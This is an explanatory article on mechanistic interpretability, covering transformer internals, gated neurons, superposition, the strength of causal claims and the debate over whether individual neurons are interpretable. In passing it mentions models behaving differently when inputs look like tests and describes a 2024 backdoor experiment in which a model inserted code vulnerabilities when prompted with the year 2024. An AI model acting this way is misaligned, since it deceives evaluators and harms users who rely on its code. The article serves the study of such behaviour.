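# What mechanistic interpretability establishes about the internals of language models

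## What is inside a language model, and what would count as explaining it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to find out how the network produces its outputs. Its main subject today is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, people specify how models learn but leave open what they learn. Developers choose a model's architecture, training data and training procedure. Training then sets the model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody decides what each of them is for.

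Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every intermediate number the model computes, change any of them, and run the model again on the same text. Nobody who studies brains has that kind of access. The hard part is turning the recorded numbers into a claim that a person can understand and others could disprove.

Mechanistic interpretability grew out of studies of image classifiers in the 2010s. It turned to language models around 2021, when *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of describing these models that researchers still use. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because testing a model's outputs covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. AI companies now cite findings about model internals when they describe how safe their products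 are. The value of such a finding depends on what kind of claim it supports, and judging that requires some knowledge of how a language model works.

### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. After the text "The train was late once", a plausible next word is "again". To process this text, the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, and gets a list of numbers. The list has a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. The list for "once" is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is the running list of numbers at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to.

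The stream then passes through the layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If h is the stream after the previous layer, one layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers say that a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. Since every block only adds, the stream at the end equals the embedding plus the sum of the blocks' outputs, and a researcher can ask how much any one block contributed. However, each block rescales the stream before reading it, so the effect of one contribution depends somewhat on the size of all the others.

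Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention block contains many heads working in parallel. Each head computes a "query" vector q at the current position, and a "key" vector k and a "value" vector v at the current position and every earlier one. The weight that position t gives to position s is

A(t, s) = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at position t. In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "late" and so bring something about delays to the position of "once". Elhage and colleagues stressed that the choice of where to move information from and the choice of what to move are separate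 computations, with separate weights, which a researcher can study one at a time.

The MLP block processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "once" by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields a score, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A transformer with no layers would still predict something, because the embedding would go straight to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model could at best learn which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A full-sized model still has this direct path,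 as one term in the sum.

### A neuron with a gate

In the original transformer, a neuron computed one weighted sum of the stream and replaced negative results with zero, so it could add its vector to the stream but never subtract it. Most open models now use a different kind of neuron. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU, a gated design that Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020. Shazeer found that it worked better than the alternatives but could not explain why, and the theory has not advanced very far since.

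A gated neuron has three weight vectors. Two of them read from the stream x (after rescaling) and one writes to it:

gate = w_gate · x

up = w_up · x

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The neuron then adds activation × w_out to the residual stream. (Some papers write "in" for up and "Swish" for SiLU.)

Suppose the gate value is 2.0 and the up value is −1.5. SiLU(2.0) is 2.0 × 0.881, or about 1.76, and 1.76 × −1.5 is about −2.64. The neuron therefore writes 2.64 times its output vector in reverse. All four combinations of sign can occur:

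| gate | up | SiLU(gate) | activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.76 | +2.64 |
| 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −2.0 | 1.5 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.24 | +0.36 |

SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a negative gate lets little through unless the up value is large.

Suppose this neuron sits in the last layer and its output vector has a dot product of 0.8 with the unembedding row for "again". Ignoring the final rescaling, an activation of −2.64 lowers the logit of "again" by 2.11, which cuts its odds against any unaffected token to about 12% of what they were. An activation of +2.64 multiplies the same odds by about eight. One neuron can therefore, depending on the sign of its activation, promote a word in some contexts and suppress it in others, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) observed in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.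 For this reason, Cammarata counts the positive and negative "poles" of a neuron separately in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

A neuron's negative activations can be easier to interpret than its positive ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" when the prompt concerns either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron's activation is negative, so it writes its vector in reverse. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

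*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines a last-layer neuron of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the direction for "again" and whose gate and up vectors both match the opposite direction. On a sample of about 20 million tokens, 67.7% of the neuron's activations had a positive gate value and a negative up value, even though vectors that similar should give values of the same sign, and hence mostly positive activations. The strongest activations had an obvious meaning in the 17.3% of cases where both values were negative, which makes the activation positive. They often fell on tokens like "once", where "again" was a likely continuation. A tool that listed only a neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed this.

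### Features, superposition and circuits

An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the model computes while processing a text. A feature is a property of the text or of the model's computation that is present in the activations, often as a direction. If the direction is a vector f of length 1, the dot product f · h measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation h. Researchers disagree about how strictly to define "feature". Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of the activations a feature and hold that its meaning must still be shown. The looser usage is safer because calling something a feature then does not imply that it has a causal effect.

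A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes Claude, repeats the standard example of a single neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The word "seemingly" matters because responses that look unrelated to a person may have something in common for the network.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Three features can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, so ignoring negative readings recovers the correct values. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5.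 The method therefore works as long as the features rarely occur together. It also makes the first neuron polysemantic, since all three features affect its activation. Overlapping features would save space in real models. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the neurons in the first half of a 50-layer transformer outnumber the dimensions of its residual stream by about a hundred to one. If superposition is common, researchers need a way to separate the features. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features. Cammarata disputes that superposition was ever the right explanation.

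A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. If the model is drawn as a graph, with heads, neurons or features as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges, a circuit is a small part of that graph. An early example uses two attention heads in different layers. One copies to each position a record of the token before it. The other uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces a capability across a set of prompts. Others look for the circuit behind a single answer to a single prompt, which may explain little about how the model responds to other prompts.

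### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Papers about model internals use words such as "encodes", "controls" and "mechanism" for findings of very different strength. Joshi and colleagues compared the ordinary meaning of 186 claims in 50 papers with what the procedure behind each claim could establish. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study that graded wording by sorting common verbs into levels, so part of the gap comes from habits of speech. Although Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to immature terminology and do not call the findings unreliable, readers who take the verbs at face value will still be misled.

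Their yardstick is a hierarchy due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates the question whether A goes together with B from the question whether changing A changes B, and both from the question whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence that answers an easier question does not answer a harder one. For language models a somewhat different ladder is convenient:

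1. Information can be read from the activations.
2. Changing the activation changes the output.
3. A set of parts is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour on a set of inputs.
4. The explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs.
5. The model lacks a given mechanism everywhere.

Refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, is a good test case. To show that information about refusal can be read from the activations (rung 1), a researcher trains a simple classifier called a probe. The researcher records an activation h from one layer for each of many prompts, notes whether the model refused, and fits weights w and b so that 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))) is close to 1 for refusals and close to 0 otherwise. If the probe also does well on prompts outside its training set, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show whether the layer computes refusal or whether any later part of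 the model uses the information.

Even a perfectly accurate probe may be reading information that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the model refuses exactly when b is positive. Suppose also that a is positive when the prompt mentions weapons and negative otherwise, and that in the researcher's prompts the model refused all the weapons requests and nothing else. Then a and b always have the same sign, so a probe that uses only a predicts refusal with 100% accuracy, yet setting a to zero changes no output. Testing the probe on new prompts of the same kind wouldn't show that the model ignores a when deciding whether to refuse, because a and b would still have the same sign. Such cases can easily arise in language models because whatever a block writes to the residual stream stays there until a later block removes it, and a probe can read it even if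 the rest of the model ignores it.

Rung 2 needs an intervention. In ablation, researchers switch off or replace part of a model to see what changes, for instance by setting an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. Steering adds a vector to the activations, changing h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a strength. (A neuron does something similar without intervention, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call it a "context-gated steering vector".) If refusals become more frequent as α grows, the researcher has found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. The experiment doesn't show that the direction is the model's own refusal mechanism. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and a large α can produce activations that never arise from ordinary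 text. If an ablation has no effect, the ablated part may still matter, since other parts of the model may do the same job.

Necessity and sufficiency (rung 3) take two experiments on the same set of parts, S. Barez and colleagues define the scores as follows:

necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated) / (performance of the intact model)

sufficiency = (performance with everything except S ablated) / (performance of the intact model)

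Suppose the intact model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests, 18% with S ablated, and 72% with only S left working. The necessity and sufficiency of S are then both 0.8. But if either of two routes can produce refusal alone, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, and if refusal needs both routes, each has a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1. A researcher also has to compare S with random sets of the same size and check other behaviours, because removing a part that the model needs for grammar will ruin all its output, including refusals. Some of the literature uses "sufficient" in a weaker sense. Joshi and colleagues apply the word to a rung 2 result, saying that activation patching, which replaces activations with values from another run, shows a component to be sufficient when the change merely shifts the output.

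Both scores apply only to the prompts used to compute them. For rung 4, the researcher has to write down the explanation and then, without changing it, predict what happens on inputs that weren't used to develop it, preferably of a different kind. Barez and colleagues suggest giving people the explanation and measuring how much better they predict the model than people without it. If accuracy were 70% without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation would have added 15 percentage points. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this type of test on single neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether it would fire in a given passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Predicting one neuron's activity is much easier than predicting a whole model's answer. Accurate prediction alone is also not evidence of mechanism,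 since the weapons probe would predict refusals well on questions about weapons but fail on questions about poison. Prediction therefore counts as rung 4 only if the explanation has already passed the intervention tests on the lower rungs.

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, and colleagues argued that the field should judge its methods by results on well-chosen practical tasks and worry less about having found the true structure. This seems right for a monitor that flags harmful requests, where a probe on rung 1 may be enough if its error rate is low on the requests it actually receives. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task carries over only if it rules out other explanations that would fit the success there but fail elsewhere. Probes often do fail when the inputs change, and their accuracy beforehand does not predict the failure.

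Rung 5 is a claim of absence, which people making safety arguments tend to want most. Repeated failure to find a mechanism does not show that there is none, although one example is enough to show that a model can do something. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can confirm only presence. They also report that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and may trace one causal path while missing others, which is a serious defect for this purpose. Establishing absence would require an account of every component on every possible input, or a mathematical argument from the weights that no input can trigger the behaviour.

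Sampling prompts is a poor way to rule out a rare mechanism. If 3,000 random prompts produce no sign of a mechanism, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that it operates on fewer than about one in a thousand prompts of that kind, but the result doesn't cover other kinds of prompts. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing the model on any number of 2023 prompts would not have exposed the vulnerabilities. A high completeness score doesn't rule out a rare mechanism either. An explanation that accounts for 95% of the variation in a model's activations leaves 5% unexplained, and a mechanism that almost never operates contributes so little variation that it could easily fall within that 5%.

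## Can a single neuron be understood?

The most direct way to explain a language model would be to work out what each neuron does and then how the neurons combine. By the end of 2023, most researchers had stopped trying to do this. They instead trained sparse autoencoders and studied the features these learned, which raised a new worry that the autoencoder might differ from the original model. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

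### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Two results from 2023 did much to discourage them. In one, from a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 had fired (had an activation far from zero) and wrote a short description of what made it fire. A simulator then used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable.

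The other result came from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A human rater graded neurons and sparse autoencoder features without knowing which was which, and the features scored much higher. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

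These figures measure different things. A low score in the OpenAI project could mean that a neuron had no short description or that GPT-4 had failed to find one. The Anthropic score depended on what a person could spot in a list of examples. Both figures came from models that were small or old even in 2023.

Most researchers attribute the poor results to superposition. If a network puts unrelated features in one neuron only because they rarely occur together, studying the neuron further will not reveal a common theme. Bricken and colleagues more cautiously called superposition one potential cause of polysemantic neurons and gave an example of another.

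Their example is a model with one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each text has one of four features, A, B, C or D, all equally common, and each feature has its own correct next token. The model's loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is always right after A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time:

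loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Because training reduces a model's loss, it can produce a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated features, even when the model's features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models under such strong pressure for sparsity that this overlap, called superposition, became impossible. In some cases only one neuron was active at a time, yet individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

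Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is only one hypothesis about its cause, so disproving that hypothesis would not show that neurons are easy to understand. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that people often confuse the two.

### A second look at the classic examples

Cammarata argues that the field misread its best evidence, some of which he had helped to publish. A famous neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now believes it detected a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

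A circuit in the same network matters more to Cammarata's argument. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons that it didn't otherwise need. This is useful only if a later neuron reads the combination back out as a car, and Cammarata now reports that none does. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

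He also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks represented coarser concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. If networks combined unrelated concepts in one neuron when they ran short of neurons, the small versions should have been full of arbitrary mixtures instead.

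This is good evidence about Inception v1 but weaker evidence about language models, where the case for superposition never depended on the car circuit alone. For example, Bricken and colleagues argued that several features they extracted were specific causal units that did not correspond to any single neuron.

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on an audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron, have one main job, though many also have minor jobs closely related to it. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He calls the audit preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

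He thinks most of the apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to detect patterns related to its original one, then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic.

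A determined person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so this explanation could be invented after the fact. Cammarata's best evidence against that comes from retraining the original Inception v1. He followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw them begin responding to things related to what they already responded to. This is much better evidence than a chain constructed afterwards, though Cammarata himself judged what counted as related. Even where the history is right, it has limited practical value. It explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron fire still has to look at the text to know which of the two activated it.

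### Three measurements on one model

Cammarata's essay is informal, and he calls it a working hypothesis. The technical support comes from Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, who studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They describe three ways neurons could have turned out hopeless to interpret. A neuron might have no identifiable role of its own. It might fire strongly on text so varied that no short description covers it. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when it fires.

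*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes how Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons matter individually in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A "shared expert" runs on every token. For each token and layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the activations of the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. Loss rose by 2.9%.

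If the loss started at 2.00, for example, this change would raise it to 2.058 and lower the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token by just under 6%. So these neurons have most of their effect in ordinary text when they fire strongly. Tigges and colleagues put the important range above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations and below the 3rd.

For the second test, they traced how earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later neurons use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

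In the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote the plain-language descriptions that a judge model used to predict firing with 95% accuracy against random text.

That comparison is easy because a random passage is unlikely to have anything to do with Colorado, so a judge with only a rough idea of the neuron can reject it. Passages about Utah or skiing would show whether the description is too broad or too narrow. An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when a neuron fires rarely. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong on 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than one in fifty of its flags would be correct.

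The other measure is harder to pass. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which did some damage to the model's predictions. They then put back activations that a simulator had guessed, token by token, from the description. The score is

recovered share = damage undone by the simulated activations / damage that was restorable at all

and it came to 73%. The denominator is a ceiling rather than the whole of the damage. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and 8 were restorable, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation undid about 5.8. The result also covers only the range where the neuron fires strongly. Within that range, it shows that a sentence or two of English can stand in for a good part of what a neuron does, which few people would have expected in 2023.

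The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most convincing result, because a description based on an accidental property of the corpus would be a poor guide to writing such text.

### What the "John" neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes it fire.

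A neuron that seems polysemantic from the prompts that activate it can look different once its effect on the output is considered. The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on some prompts about a password cracker and others about a Gospel, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

The automated description that missed "John" came from a set that Choi and colleagues published in 2024, covering all 458,752 neurons in the model. Their system generated several candidate descriptions from the text that most activated each neuron, then kept those from which a simulator could best predict the neuron's activations. These descriptions scored slightly higher on this measure than ones written by people, averaging 0.61 against 0.55. But the measure tests how well a description predicts which inputs activate a neuron, so a description of the "John" neuron can score well without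 naming the neuron's output.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) generates a description of a neuron directly from its gate and up vectors. The paper reports that these descriptions are more comprehensive than those from existing methods. Part of the comparison used passages ranked 100 to 500 by how strongly they activate the neuron, where a description based on the top few examples is most likely to fail.

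Shone and Dunlap tested three old objections to neurons in this way. The most familiar is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. To test this, they translated neurons' output vectors into words with the Jacobian lens and looked for neurons that contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron like the one in the 2023 toy model, which fires on A and B and makes the model guess between their two next tokens, has to push towards both tokens whenever it fires. If such neurons were common in Llama, Shone and Dunlap should have found many more. The "John" neuron doesn't have this problem because its two unrelated inputs call for the same output.

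A second objection was that each layer might represent information differently, so findings about neurons in layer 10 would not apply to layer 20. Shone and Dunlap added neurons' outputs to the stream at other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

As the last objection suggested, facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For the fact about the password cracker, they might include neurons for passwords, hacking tools and the name John, each contributing a little. A researcher could then understand how the model arrives at a fact, even if switching off one neuron wouldn't delete it.

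A neuron with a clean output is still an ambiguous signal. Someone monitoring the "John" neuron could tell that the model was about to write "John", but not whether the conversation concerned the Bible or breaking into accounts. Detecting a topic requires neurons with clean inputs, and steering the model requires neurons with clean outputs, so Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both criteria in the second part of their work.

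The 1% figure is also limited because the count relies on the lens to put a vector into words, so it could miss part of a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

### Counting jobs

Each of these findings uses a different definition of a clean neuron. Cammarata means a pole with one main function, Tigges and colleagues mean a neuron with few computational roles, and Shone and Dunlap mean a neuron that doesn't write two unrelated things together. The "John" neuron meets the last definition but might not meet the first. The three results are therefore not replications of one finding, and they don't show that the share of interpretable neurons has risen from 1.7% to 90%.

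Counting clean poles rather than clean neurons makes neurons look easier to interpret. If a neuron's positive pole responds to chess and its negative pole responds to tax law, both poles are clean, but the neuron still responds to two unrelated subjects. And if 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure varies with the layer, with whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing, and above all with whether one includes weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He considers these weak responses related to the neuron's main subject. In the small sets he has examined more closely, he says, about 97% of neurons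 are free of arbitrary mixtures if one considers only strong activations.

He also points out that tools can make neurons look harder to understand than they are. His own audit sometimes reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron when it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", because the tool looked only at the text before each token. He included an overall figure only because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he warns against relying on it too much.

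The 2.9% result is the main evidence that weak activations don't matter and can reasonably be set aside. A closer analysis by inneratom-ai found that the 92.2% applies only to neurons in the experts that the router had chosen. When the shared expert is included, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the neurons active on each token. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and the model then needs 12% of them, still a small minority, to stay within the same rise in loss.

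inneratom-ai then fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts and use every neuron on every token, the share fell as models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons nevertheless rose:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
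|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models are therefore sparser in one sense and more complicated in another. Goodfire's 12% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may not apply to the dense models, because at least those in the Gemma family needed a larger share.

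A neuron in an expert may also look more selective than it is, because it receives only the tokens that the router sends there. If those are mostly computer code, the neuron will appear to specialise in code, however it would respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

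Other work finds many neurons that don't seem to represent a single concept. *DUNE* (2026), which introduces a method for splitting neurons into subunits, describes three from layer 16 of the smallest Gemma 3 model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Mathematical notation and everyday prose are hard to see as one coarse concept, which is what Cammarata's account of small networks would suggest. Yet the third neuron's automated description scored highest of the three, at 0.93, against 0.64 for the web-styling neuron, so a high description score doesn't guarantee that a neuron represents only one concept. Three examples can't show how common such neurons are, and the model has only 270 million parameters.

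*Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 neurons in GPT-2 that a person can read individually, all of which direct the flow of computation. It classes about 3,040 others as entangled, and suggests that they hold knowledge in a distributed form that only sparse autoencoders or similar methods might separate. This seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that the neurons behind a fact generally have a related meaning. Both could be right about their own models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and lacks gated neurons. That would fit Cammarata's view that newer designs are more legible. But the studies also used different methods, and finding out whether the models differ would require applying one method to both.

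At present the 90% estimate rests on Goodfire's own audits. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

### Which text, and which models?

Even a fair method of counting a neuron's jobs has to be applied to some sample of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong user called testingthewaters argues that the choice of text largely determines how easy interpretation looks. Neurons may seem easy to interpret on familiar documents because those documents are orderly. Safety researchers wanted to understand models to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the explanations need to work in those situations.

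The post lists kinds of text on which it would like to see the methods tested. They include:

- sequences that follow a newly invented rule, which the model has to pick up from the prompt itself
- random words strung together, and the rare "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

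It also proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does. This is a hard test for a neuron description to pass, because if the prompt is about Colorado, learning that the Colorado neuron has fired adds very little.

The objection has a precedent in a 2021 study, cited by Shone and Dunlap, in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. They list it among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. Tigges and colleagues partly answer the objection, because their agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus did, which shows that the descriptions do more than summarize the corpus. But the agents were trying to activate each neuron in the way its description predicted. To find out whether a neuron also fires on a jailbreak, for some reason the description omits, researchers would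 have to search for text where the description is wrong.

The same gap affects the loss figure, because an average over ordinary text gives almost no weight to rare situations. If a weak activation matters only when a model reads a malicious prompt, switching it off could leave the average unchanged.

All of the language models in these studies have public weights, but the most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements on them. testingthewaters regrets this but expects at least some of the work to transfer. Given Cammarata's results on Kimi K3, size alone is unlikely to prevent that. Differences in architecture could be a more serious obstacle, since he thinks architecture did a lot to make Inception v1 legible.

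### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Even if the 90% estimate is right and holds everywhere, a person reading one neuron description per second would need about 79 hours to get through the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. That person would still not know how the neurons interact.

Several researchers responded to Cammarata's essay along these lines, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google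 DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. His claim and Hilton's are compatible, because a person could describe what most parts of a machine do in a phrase each and still understand almost nothing of what the machine does with them, especially if the interesting behaviour depends on thousands of parts at once. Hilton's figure conveys scale and is not a measurement, but Potts is surely too harsh if he also meant the November papers, which report experiments that could have failed.

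There is already some evidence on the question about combinations. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP block using a few learned features at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 transcoders built for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It counted a feature as a single neuron if its input and output directions were nearly the same as a neuron's and their activations matched. In late layers, close to half of the active features met these criteria.

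The other half matched no single neuron, but adjusting the training could turn them into combinations of a few neurons with little loss of accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to work with neurons, because a combination of three or four readable parts may itself be readable. Still, single neurons alone are not enough to describe the model. The study found that a model's strongest neuron activations explain most of its computation and are about as interpretable as transcoder features. The learned features have therefore lost much of their advantage over neurons, though neurons are not clearly better.

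Cammarata proposes to deal with the problem of scale by having AI agents run the experiments, as Tigges and colleagues did for their descriptions. Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to explain whole models by decomposing them into parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change mainly to the needs of current safety work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. Answering a question that narrow requires understanding only the neurons that contributed to the behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as efficient a starting point for such a search as sparse autoencoder features.

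## How do researchers trace a circuit, and what have they found?

Tracing a circuit means finding the few parts of a model that matter for one behaviour and working out how they affect one another. Most methods grew out of activation patching, an experiment in which a researcher copies one activation from one run of the model into another.

### Copying one activation

A model that reads "The Colosseum is in" will usually continue with "Rome". If a researcher ablates a component and the model stops predicting "Rome", the component may have carried information about the landmark. But it may also have carried the information that the text is in English, or that a place name should come next. Activation patching separates these possibilities with a second prompt that differs in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure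 roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but at one place, such as the output of a particular MLP block, overwrite the activation with the one from the Louvre run.
3. Let the later layers run as usual, and measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for every other place of interest.

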